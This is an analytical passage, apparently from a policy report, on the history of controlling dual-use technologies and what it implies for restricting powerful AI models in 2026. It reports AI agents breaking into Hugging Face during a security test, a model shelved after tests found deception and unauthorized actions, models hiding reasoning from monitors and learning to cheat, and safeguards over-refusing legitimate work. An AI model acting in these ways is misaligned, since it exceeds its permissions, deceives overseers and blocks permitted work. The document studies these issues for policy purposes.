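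Venice could not have kept the telescope to itself. Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle-maker, applied for a Dutch patent in October 1608, and the authorities refused it because other people already knew how to make the device. Shops in Paris were selling telescopes by the following spring. In England, Thomas Harriot looked at the moon through one about two weeks before Galileo climbed the tower in Venice. Galileo worked out the design after hearing reports of the Dutch invention.

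The telescope itself gave navies a military advantage, and nobody managed to control it. This did little lasting harm, because rival navies soon had telescopes too and the advantage largely cancelled out. The telescope is a good precedent for the reassuring view, but only for dangers that shrink when rivals gain the same ability. The danger of a deliberate epidemic grows instead, because each additional group able to start one adds to the risk.

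### From the cyclotron to the calutron

Ernest Lawrence and his student Stanley Livingston built the first cyclotrons at Berkeley in the early 1930s. A cyclotron is a particle accelerator in which a magnet bends charged particles into a spiral while an alternating voltage speeds them up on each lap. Physicists used it to study atomic nuclei, and doctors soon wanted the radioactive isotopes it could make.

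A similar magnet can sort uranium. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, but the Hiroshima bomb needed mostly the lighter uranium-235. If a voltage V accelerates an ion of mass m and charge q, a magnetic field of strength B will bend it into a circle of radius

r = √(2mV / q) / B.

The heavier isotope's circle is therefore larger by a factor of √(238/235), or about 0.6 per cent. After a half-circle of 1.2 metres' radius, the two beams arrive about 1.5 centimetres apart, so separate pockets can collect them.

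Lawrence converted one of his cyclotrons to try this in late 1941. In January 1942 a nine-hour run produced 18 micrograms of partly enriched uranium. At that rate, making the 64 kilograms used in the Hiroshima bomb would have taken more than three million years.

The danger therefore came from production on a huge scale. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Manhattan Project built 1,152 of the separators, called calutrons. Copper was scarce, so it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets. Designing and repairing calutrons took rare expertise, but many of the operators were young women straight out of high school. Their supervisors taught them to keep the dials in range without telling them what the machines did.

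Attempts to keep the knowledge secret mostly failed. Hatz's review describes how the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear fission, with limited success at best, and how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Toby Ord, whose work she reviews, expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as closely guarded as Los Alamos.

Governments had more success controlling the material. From 1946 American law gave the federal government control of enriched uranium, and since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency has developed a system of inspections to account for it in many countries. The system has sometimes failed. Iraq secretly built calutrons in the 1980s, and inspectors discovered them only after the Gulf War of 1991. By then Iraq had made far too little enriched uranium for a bomb.

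Cyclotrons remained widely available, and hospitals and their suppliers now use more than a thousand of them to make isotopes for scans and treatment. American troops once treated the machines themselves as dangerous, cutting up Japan's cyclotrons in November 1945 and dumping them in the sea. American physicists protested that the cyclotrons were research tools with no value for making bombs, and the War Department admitted that destroying them had been a mistake.

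### Computers, from ENIAC to export limits

The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate how to aim artillery. It was finished too late for the war, and its first large job, which began in December 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The results looked promising, but later calculations showed that the design would not work. The computer was dangerous only because of its calculations, which physicists from Los Alamos had to specify.

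The US government later tried to keep the fastest computers from other countries' weapons laboratories. In the mid-1960s it held back an American supercomputer that France wanted for nuclear research, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. *Mind the Gap* (2024) recounts that the US adopted export controls on high-performance computers in the 1970s, targeting the Soviet Union.

These controls had some effect because only a few companies could build the fastest machines, and customers depended on those companies for spare parts and repairs. The US could also attach conditions to a sale, as it did in the late 1980s when it let India buy a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon but insisted on safeguards against using it for weapons work.

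Then ordinary computers caught up. In 1996 American companies needed a licence to sell a computer to military customers in countries such as Russia and China if it could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. In 1999 the limits covered the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, and Apple ran an advertisement that called it a weapon. By 2002 the government had raised the 1996 limit to 190,000 million, 95 times as high, or a doubling about every 11 months. Customers could also connect many cheap machines to get much of the performance of an expensive one.

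The controls delayed some buyers for some years, but they didn't keep nuclear weapons from countries determined to build them. The US now puts more effort into restricting the advanced chips that companies use to train AI.

### Machines that write DNA

A biologist can send a gene's sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 researchers in New York State showed that this could be dangerous when they used DNA they had ordered to build working poliovirus from its published sequence. In 2006 a British newspaper had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address.

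The sequences were already public, and most of the machines' uses were beneficial, so the companies decided to screen orders. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. US government guidance followed in 2010. But both were voluntary, and the consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. In 2024 the government moved to require recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen orders, but the following year a new administration ordered a rewrite of the policy. Benchtop machines may also let more users make DNA themselves.

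It is hard to tell whether screening has worked. Nobody is known to have carried out an attack with a synthesised virus, but lack of tacit knowledge may have stopped more people than screening did. Screening also depends on software being able to recognise harmful sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could alter harmful proteins so that the software failed to detect many of them. The software's makers then released patches that fixed most of the problem.

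### What made control possible

Five features explain most of the differences between these cases. High costs and scarce parts leave a government with fewer suppliers to watch. An instrument that is hard to copy stays with its owner. If an instrument has few other uses, restricting it inconveniences few people. If only experts can operate it, control may be unnecessary because hardly anyone could misuse it.

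| Instrument | High cost | Scarce parts | Hard to copy | Narrow use | Needs skilled operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope, 1609 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Calutron plant, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Supercomputer, 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| DNA made to order | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| AI model served by its developer | To build, not to use | Yes | Yes, if security holds | No | Less and less |
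| AI model that anyone can download | No | Partly | No | No | Less and less |

**Cost.** Only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but using one is cheap, as the price of Astra's ten August proofs showed. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that high costs and restricted access may slow AI's effect on mathematics. That could be true for a department that wants every student to use the best model all day. The cost would not stop a criminal group that needs the model for a week, and someone who downloads a model pays nothing for its training.

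Researchers often compare AI chips to uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training a model to enriching uranium, since both depend on a hard-to-produce input that governments could regulate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that large data centres, like nuclear power stations, are easy to detect and monitor.

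The comparison with nuclear weapons works well for training a model but poorly for copying and running it. Each new bomb needs more enriched uranium, while a developer can train a model once and make any number of copies. Running a large model still takes expensive chips, but far fewer than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* observes that countries with information about how to design a nuclear weapon often still could not build one. A trained AI model, however, is itself information. The paper therefore recommends putting controls in place before model weights become so widely available that safeguards are no longer effective.

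**Ease of copying.** A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transmit in a little over two hours. By contrast, the US needed a small city and a loan of silver from the Treasury to build calutrons in large numbers. A developer can't take back weights it has published. If it instead serves the model from its own computers, it has to protect the weights from thieves, because a single theft could end its control over the model.

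**Narrowness of use.** Specialised provers have narrow uses, but *Nature* reports that many of AI's advances in mathematics came from general-purpose systems. Restrictions on these systems affect programmers, teachers and doctors as well as mathematicians.

**Skilled operators.** Writing in the Spectator about a newcomer who found a proof with AI's help, Bhattacharya suggests that work which once took years of specialist training may become open to anyone with persistence, imagination and the right tools. Etingof and Gerovitch say that models can produce a decent result within an hour with little or no help from a mathematician. But Chen's experience shows that expertise still matters. He chose the problem and decided which approaches to drop, and his system includes more than a thousand skills recorded from earlier projects and a library of over 4,000 pages on his field.

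Adding up each row would be misleading, because a single bottleneck can be enough to control the danger if every dangerous use has to pass through it. Enriched uranium is such a bottleneck for one kind of bomb. The developer's servers are another when people can reach a model only through them. The developer can see each request, refuse it, or close the account, which gives it more control than the US government had over India's Cray. A model that anyone can download has no comparable bottleneck, except perhaps the chips needed to run it.

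Controlling one company's servers also achieves little if a rival offers a similar model. Chen used models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi) and built his system so that he could replace any of them. He next plans to test models that run on his own machines. If a downloadable model is good enough for the task, a refusal from the developer of a better one does little to hinder the user.

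*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggests cryptography as a closer comparison than any physical instrument. Encryption algorithms and AI models are both immaterial, run on ordinary hardware, have many legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. The paper cites export controls on encryption as one example of poor regulation. The comparison fits downloadable models best. It fits less well when a developer hosts the model, because people can then use it without having a copy, whereas users of encryption software need one.

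Boulanin and colleagues add that the computing power and infrastructure needed to repurpose a model depend on the model's type and training data. Some downloadable models are therefore harder to misuse than others. A model that already has the dangerous skill needs little adaptation, while a biological model trained without data on human viruses would need new data and expert work.

### One model for many fields

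Critics of the nuclear comparison object that a bomb is a narrow military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz lists further objections: AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

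The objection about breadth raises the most serious problem for control. Inspectors can monitor uranium and leave a hospital's cyclotron alone because the two are separate. In a general-purpose model, the weights that help with a proof in number theory also help with an exploit. A government can ban the model and lose its help with proofs, or permit it and have to judge individual requests, many of which look alike. For example, a student asking why a program crashes may type the same words as an attacker studying that crash.

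Defenders of the reassuring view can reply that computers are general too, and that the way governments handled them might also be good enough for AI. The same computer can predict the weather, run a payroll or simulate a warhead, yet governments have let billions of people own one. They restricted only the fastest machines, and otherwise relied on punishing fraud, break-ins and other harmful uses.

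The reply is a strong one against the view that generality alone makes a tool too dangerous to sell. But a computer needs a program for each task, and for most of the computer's history someone with the right expertise had to write it. ENIAC could help with the hydrogen bomb only if its users could already describe the bomb in equations. A general-purpose model can write the program itself and explain the result, so it removes part of a barrier that made general computers safer.

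This matters more where the need for expertise was a larger part of the barrier. It was a large part in hacking, where a model can write an exploit and test it within minutes. In biology, the novices in the laboratory trial mostly failed even with AI advice, so the comparison with computers is more reassuring there, at least for beginners using 2025 models.

### Instruments that act

Unlike a telescope, some AI systems choose what to investigate. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, dates the first discoveries by such a machine to the 2000s. His robot Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability it assigned to each. King calls such systems agents and warns that they could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

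Chen also acknowledges that his comparison has limits, writing that his AI system did "far more than a telescope does". He still denies it authorship because it can't be held responsible for what it produces. Someone who gives such a system a goal and leaves it running may not know what it will do next, and so can be responsible for harm they didn't intend.

King wants controls to target dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than whole fields of research. Limits on supercomputers controlled a capability, and DNA companies check their users. Controls on actions have fewer precedents among scientific instruments, because an instrument such as the calutron, which enriched uranium, could not act on its own.

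Computers again provide a partial precedent. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled perhaps a tenth of the internet. Morris apparently did not mean to cause damage. His program could follow only the instructions he had given it, so experts who took one copy apart knew how to stop the rest. By contrast, the AI agents that entered real companies' systems during security tests in 2026 could choose their next step based on what they found. Checking customers' identities would not have prevented those intrusions, because the testers themselves were running the agents.

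## What caution could consist of and what it costs

Premise 4 of the argument for caution is that restrictions would prevent enough harm to justify their drawbacks. Restrictions can range from an extra week of tests to a halt in training, and someone can reasonably support some and oppose others.

| Measure | Danger it addresses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Releasing a model without knowing what it can do | The developer, and users who have to wait |
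| Tiered access (riskiest functions for vetted users only) | Outsiders who misuse the model | Legitimate users without approval, especially security staff |
| Publishing results but withholding the model | Outsiders who misuse the model | Researchers outside the company |
| Delaying training | A model that does harm while its developer is still training or testing it | The developer, and everyone who would have used the later model |
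| Review before publication | A result that is itself an attack, such as a way to break a cipher | Authors, and readers who get the result late or never |

One measure can't replace another. Tiered access doesn't protect against a published theorem that breaks a cipher, because anyone can use the theorem without the model, and review before publication won't stop a model from escaping its test environment.

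Testing is usually the least burdensome precaution, but it helps only if the developer acts on bad results. *OpenAI Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra After Tests Find Deception and Unauthorized Actions* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a case where OpenAI did. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later, so customers did not wait long for a better model.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a further measure that would restrict nobody. A clearinghouse run by the US government would collect reports of dangerous AI abilities from developers and independent researchers, and pass the serious ones to agencies and companies able to respond. Taxpayers would fund the office, and developers would give up some secrecy. The warnings would not stop an attacker, but they would help defenders learn what to prepare for. Without that knowledge, defenders can make little use of a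 delay.

### A simple test

A restriction is worth imposing if

p × H × a > C.

Here p is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, H is the expected harm if it has that ability and access is open, a is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and C is the loss the restriction would cause. H and C have to be in the same units, which is hard when H is damage to a hospital's computers and C is slower research.

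Suppose p is 0.3, H is 100, a is 0.5 and C is 10. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 100 × 0.5 = 15, so the restriction is worth its cost. Now suppose another developer releases a comparable model that anyone can download. Attackers who meet a refusal can use that one instead, so a falls to 0.2 and the benefit to 6. The restriction now costs more than it saves, although the model is exactly as dangerous as before. (Legitimate users can switch to the open model too, which lowers C, but C would have to fall below 6 to rescue the restriction.)

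A mathematical breakthrough affects the calculation by raising p, the probability that a model is dangerous. In the worked example about predicting hacking skill, a strong result in mathematics raised p from 7 per cent to between 22 and 57 per cent. With the same H and the original a, the expected benefit rises from 3.5 to between 11 and 28.5. Such a result could therefore justify a restriction that costs 10, though only narrowly at the lower end.

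The developer would usually do better to test whether the model is dangerous before restricting it. With p at 0.3, restricting without a test gains 15 − 10 = 5 on average. A perfect test would let the developer restrict only a dangerous model, for an average gain of 0.3 × (50 − 10) = 12, so the test is worth up to 7. Once the open model exists, restricting without a test is a net loss, but testing first still gains 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3. Real tests make mistakes and are worth less, but testing can still be justified in cases where a blanket restriction is not.

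People disagree most about H, the expected harm. An H of 100 could come from a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe with a harm of 10,000. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1 per cent gets an H of 10 and a benefit from the restriction of only 1.5, and so has good reason to oppose it. Experiments on the model will not settle this disagreement, because people are disagreeing about attackers and defences.

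The formula also adds together costs and harms that fall on different people. A developer loses revenue when it restricts a model, while strangers suffer most of the harm from an attack. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to restrict too little. But it may restrict too much if keeping a model to itself gives it an advantage over its rivals.

### Astra's release

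OpenAI delayed training Astra, the model it later rated Critical for hacking, tested it before release and gave users different levels of access to it. The delay came after OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened.

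OpenAI then stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it improved the isolation of its training systems and expanded monitoring. It resumed smaller runs under stricter controls, but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher security standards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, and was still holding back some small experiments on 1 September. These pauses addressed what a model might do on its own during training, which limits on customers' access could not have helped with.

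OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. Fortune (2026) reports that the version for these customers would refuse "advanced cybersecurity tasks". OpenAI gave Astra's full hacking ability only to a small group of testers responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies that OpenAI did not name.

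Users of Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, were next in line. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026) describes the programme's two tiers. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides models for more advanced tasks, such as looking for new flaws and checking that exploits work. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced functions through Daybreak Blue.

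Besides addressing security concerns, the limited release would let OpenAI add computing capacity, a spokesperson told Fortune, because Astra was "a very large model". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, the staggered rollout frustrated users, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. Customers can't easily tell a safety limit from a shortage of computers, so a developer that calls both "caution" makes safety seem to restrict access more than it does.

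OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more. On the company's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it complied about a fifth as often. If refusals were the only safeguard and each attempt succeeded independently 8.5 per cent of the time, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). But OpenAI also screens requests with separate software, looks for misuse afterwards, and sets stricter limits on accounts that it considers risky. An attacker would also need much more than one forbidden answer to produce a working attack.

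A model that refused everything would have a 100 per cent refusal rate on bad requests, so that rate does not show how a model treats good ones. OpenAI gave no matching figure for legitimate requests in its announcement, but it admitted that Astra's safeguards would at first create "more friction than we ultimately intend". The monitoring might pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a program uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. A mathematician who leaves the model working on a proof for two days could have that work interrupted.

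Even a low rate of false alarms affects many people, because most requests are innocent. Suppose one request in a thousand is malicious, and the safeguards stop 92 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of legitimate ones. Among 100,000 requests, they would stop 92 malicious ones and 999 legitimate ones, or about eleven legitimate requests for each malicious one.

Caution hinders security staff the most, because their requests look most like an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses. Hugging Face had already met this problem while dealing with the July break-in, when Anthropic's models refused to help and it used an open Chinese model instead, according to Forlini. That episode raises C, because a defender lost help during an emergency,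 and lowers a, because an attacker could have used the same open model.

Vetting also puts the developer in an awkward position. OpenAI hopes to earn a lot from selling defensive security, so when it decides which defenders to trust, it is also choosing among its customers. A small hospital with an urgent problem may have more trouble getting approved than a large bank that already has a contract.

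### Acting before the danger is proved

On 7 August, when OpenAI slowed Astra's release, it knew only that it could not rule out Critical ability. Confirmation came 25 days later.

One reason to act on "cannot rule out" is that tests can show that a model is able to hack, but not that it isn't. If developers wait for a demonstration, it may come from an attacker. They can also easily reverse a short delay, but no one can undo the theft of a database. Astra supports this argument, because the suspicion turned out to be right and the company used the time to strengthen its safeguards.

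Opponents can reply that nobody will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in a very strong model, so a developer that took the standard literally would never release one. The standard also applies whether the chance of danger is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. A company could use it to advertise how powerful its model is, as sceptics accused Anthropic of doing with Mythos Preview, or to keep a useful tool for itself. Requiring demonstrated danger would give outsiders something to check.

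The cost-benefit test is one way to combine the two standards. A restriction breaks even when the chance of danger, p, equals C / (H × a). If H × a is 50, a delay that costs 1 is worthwhile once that chance passes 2 per cent. A restriction that costs 10 needs a chance above 20 per cent, and one that costs 40 needs a chance above 80 per cent, which is close to a demonstration. Accepting a few weeks' delay on suspicion is therefore consistent with demanding strong evidence before a company withholds a model for years.

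This works only if the delays stay short. A developer that extends a two-week pause every two weeks ends up with an indefinite restriction that nobody had to justify. To prevent this, the developer could say at the start what evidence would end the pause, and require better evidence for each extension.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI handled its next major success in mathematics differently, publishing the results but keeping the model internal. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, says that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in addition to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had begun training that model on 28 August, the day it restarted the large run it had paused. If that was the same run, the pause delayed these results by a few weeks.

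OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, accept no payment for the work. Another member, Hairer, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members had signed nothing that limited what they could say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

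AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 survey replies, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians can't use. If companies had significant results anyway, it asked them to release the results responsibly and as soon as possible, with enough information for others to judge how the model had found them.

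On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The table compares the group's main requests with OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and with details of the release from Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said it was important to continue |
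| Publish the prompts | Did not mention them in its announcement, but said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt |
| Summarise the reasoning behind each result | Published ten summaries |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Estimated computing use, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result |
| Report how many problems the model failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 |
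| Check the proofs formally where possible | Supplied Lean versions of many, and warned that some of the others could have errors |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, and said it was looking for alternatives |
| Fund work on understanding the results, with independent institutions choosing what to support | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

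The number of attempts is especially useful. If each family of results settled one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of the problems it tried. Readers who see only the 722 manuscripts could easily assume a much higher rate.

The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association was right to say that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's first request. But its charge of "total disregard" for scientific norms goes too far, because OpenAI followed several of the other recommendations at least in part.

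OpenAI said it was publishing the results to extend human knowledge and help mathematicians progress further. It also wanted to "directly empower scientists" with the model and was "working to responsibly release" it. The October announcement does not give security as the reason for holding the model back. In September the company had written that responsible deployment was important "beyond mathematics itself", because discoveries in mathematics can have many applications. That phrase could refer to security, but equally to science or the economy.

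Security would have been a plausible reason for withholding the model. Most of the proofs are probably harmless, but the general-purpose model that wrote them may also be able to hack. Publishing only the proofs shares the theorems while keeping the model from attackers. But mathematicians then cannot ask the model to explain a step or try it on their own problems, and AGMAI warned that such practices risk "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". According to a summary by the mathematician Capucci (2026), the group thinks companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models.

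If security was the reason, OpenAI would also have to explain why it could not do what it had done with Astra, which anyone can pay to use for mathematics but which refuses advanced hacking requests. The company might answer that a stronger model does more damage each time a forbidden request gets through, or that its behaviour may need more testing before customers can use it safely. It could say this without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Without an explanation, mathematicians cannot tell whether they are going without the stronger model for the sake of security, because OpenAI is short of computers or to protect its lead over its competitors.

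AGMAI's requests for information hardly conflict with security. Knowing the prompts, costs and failure rates would do little to help someone misuse a model that outsiders can't reach. It would help people estimate how capable the model is, which is useful both to mathematicians and to a government trying to estimate p.

### When the NSA wanted to review papers

Withholding a model does not help if the danger is in a theorem. The US government faced that problem in the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing the kind of cryptography its intelligence agencies had kept secret.

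In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing cryptography research could violate arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend Martin Hellman, a professor, more easily than his students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. Hellman therefore presented the students' papers at the institute's conference at Cornell University that October, while they stood beside him. At MIT, the inventors of the RSA cipher had offered to mail their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They held back the copies while lawyers considered the matter, then sent out thousands.

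In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one for a cipher device by the computer scientist George Davida and one for a voice scrambler. It withdrew both within months, after protests. That May, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private researchers to get permission before disclosing their ideas about cryptography.

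The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then argued publicly that some papers could damage national security, and called for talks with universities. The American Council on Education set up a study group whose members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida dissented, arguing that restraints on this research were unnecessary.

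Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA, which asked for few changes. The arrangement lost its importance as the field grew and spread abroad. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle on new ciphers, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Voluntary review prevented little harm that the public knows of, but it also did little harm, so it may have been worthwhile. Mandatory review would have done far more harm, because the disputed papers were mostly about protecting messages, and banks and internet companies later depended on the methods in them. The NSA had its own reason to want these methods kept quiet, since better ciphers abroad would make foreign messages harder to read. A reviewer with such an interest will tend to judge papers dangerous when they threaten it.

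The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 are a better case for secrecy, because the companies withheld methods of attack rather than methods of protection. Researchers normally treat software flaws similarly, giving maintainers time to fix them before publishing the details. Secrecy works best when it has a clear end, such as the date by which most users should have switched.

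The volume of AI mathematics makes review harder than it was in 1981. A reviewer who spent two days on each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need almost six working years. Most of the manuscripts have nothing to do with ciphers, so software could pick out the few that an expert should read. It would sometimes miss one, because a paper can present a dangerous result, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, without mentioning cryptography.

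### Keeping the strongest models inside companies

By November, some people at the companies were considering a much broader restriction. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Mills cites the Riemann proof and OpenAI's hundreds of results as public signs of how strong the unreleased models are, but the sources' fears were about controlling the models. They said training that rewards success also teaches models to cheat, and the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

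Keeping such a model internal protects against criminals who would have rented it, but not against the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved an unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test and later said those safeguards would probably have prevented the incident.

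Customers may get a safer version of a model than employees do. In Gioino (2026), *We can't trust them completely*, the AI governance researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that companies often had not put safeguards on the models they used internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxes (isolated test environments) for models in research and close monitoring for those in internal use. These measures address the right danger, but outsiders can't check how well they work without access to the company.

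Internal use also concentrates power. A company whose private model solves problems that no public model can may be able to design better products, make discoveries faster and train its next model sooner. If the model finds flaws in widely used software, the company will know about them before the software's owners do. The company can report them, as OpenAI did with those that Astra found, but everyone else has to trust it to do so. A thief or dishonest employee who copied the model would gain an ability that defenders had never been able to use.

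Stopping training would avoid these problems, but a company that stopped alone would lose much of its business and would prevent little harm if its rivals continued. An industry-wide limit would prevent more. Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for such limits, and a spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases. Some employees doubted this would be enough because they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

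Companies could also let vetted outsiders use their strongest models on company servers. Defenders could look for flaws and mathematicians could work on their own problems, while the company kept the weights and could block dangerous requests. The company would still decide who gets access. An independent body could make that decision instead, much as AGMAI wanted existing nonprofit institutions, not AI companies, to decide who receives money for studying the new proofs.

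## How words for the danger affect policy

What officials call a technology partly determines who may restrict it and on what evidence. In the early 1990s the US government called encryption software a munition, which put it in the same legal category as bombs and flamethrowers and put the State Department in charge of it. A label can also determine who has to prove what before a restriction begins, and it may change what the public will support. Laws and court records document the legal effects fairly well, but the effect on public opinion is much less certain.

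### Encryption as a munition

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein devised a cipher called Snuffle, partly to protest export rules that restricted ciphers but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that is impractical to reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because Snuffle turned such a function into a cipher. He described his method in a paper with equations, in under four pages of computer code, and in English instructions.

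The State Department told Daniel Bernstein that Snuffle, his encryption method, was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the paper, source code or instructions describing it. It exempted the paper only after he sued, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

In November 1996 President Clinton moved encryption products, except those designed for military use, to the Commerce Department's list. His memorandum, *Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 1996), now called them "dual-use" and cited their growing use to protect privacy and the importance of the market to the American economy.

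Commerce usually treats dual-use goods more leniently than the State Department treats weapons, but Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, removed much of that advantage on the same day. Commerce did not have to relax its controls when foreign companies sold comparable products, and the Justice Department gained a vote on disputed licences. Companies could export most other software freely if it was already public, but not encryption software. A programmer could send a printed listing abroad without a licence, but posting the same text on the internet counted as an export. Commerce published the new rules on 30 December, according to the GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Export Administration*.

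A district judge had found the munitions rules unconstitutional earlier that month. In August 1997 she found the Commerce rules unconstitutional too, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one. The panel objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, that a case had no deadline once it reached the president, and that applicants could not appeal to a court. These objections applied whether a product was called a "munition" or "dual-use".

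The panel also reasoned that cryptographers use code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It said that a rule requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would face scrutiny as a prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication).

That opinion never became binding. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the court withdrew it when the government asked for a rehearing before 11 judges, and the government added a large exception to its rules before the rehearing could take place. A Justice Department lawyer later told the district court that the government would not enforce several of the remaining provisions, according to the site's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). The judge dismissed the case because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat.

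The panel's reasoning would protect a proof better than an AI model. A proof, like the Snuffle paper, is meant for people to read. A model's weights are numbers for a computer to process, and the panel declined to decide whether even ordinary machine code counted as expression. Calling both the proof and the model "dangerous mathematics" obscures this difference, which could decide a lawsuit.

### Two legal names for a dangerous model

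In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". The definition, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers a model that meets all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights.
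- It applies across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

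The definition does not include skill at proofs. It would have excluded a specialised prover, even one that could recover a bank's secret key, because such a system does not apply across many contexts. It would also have excluded a small biological design tool. Astra would almost certainly have qualified, but because of its hacking ability rather than its skill at proofs.

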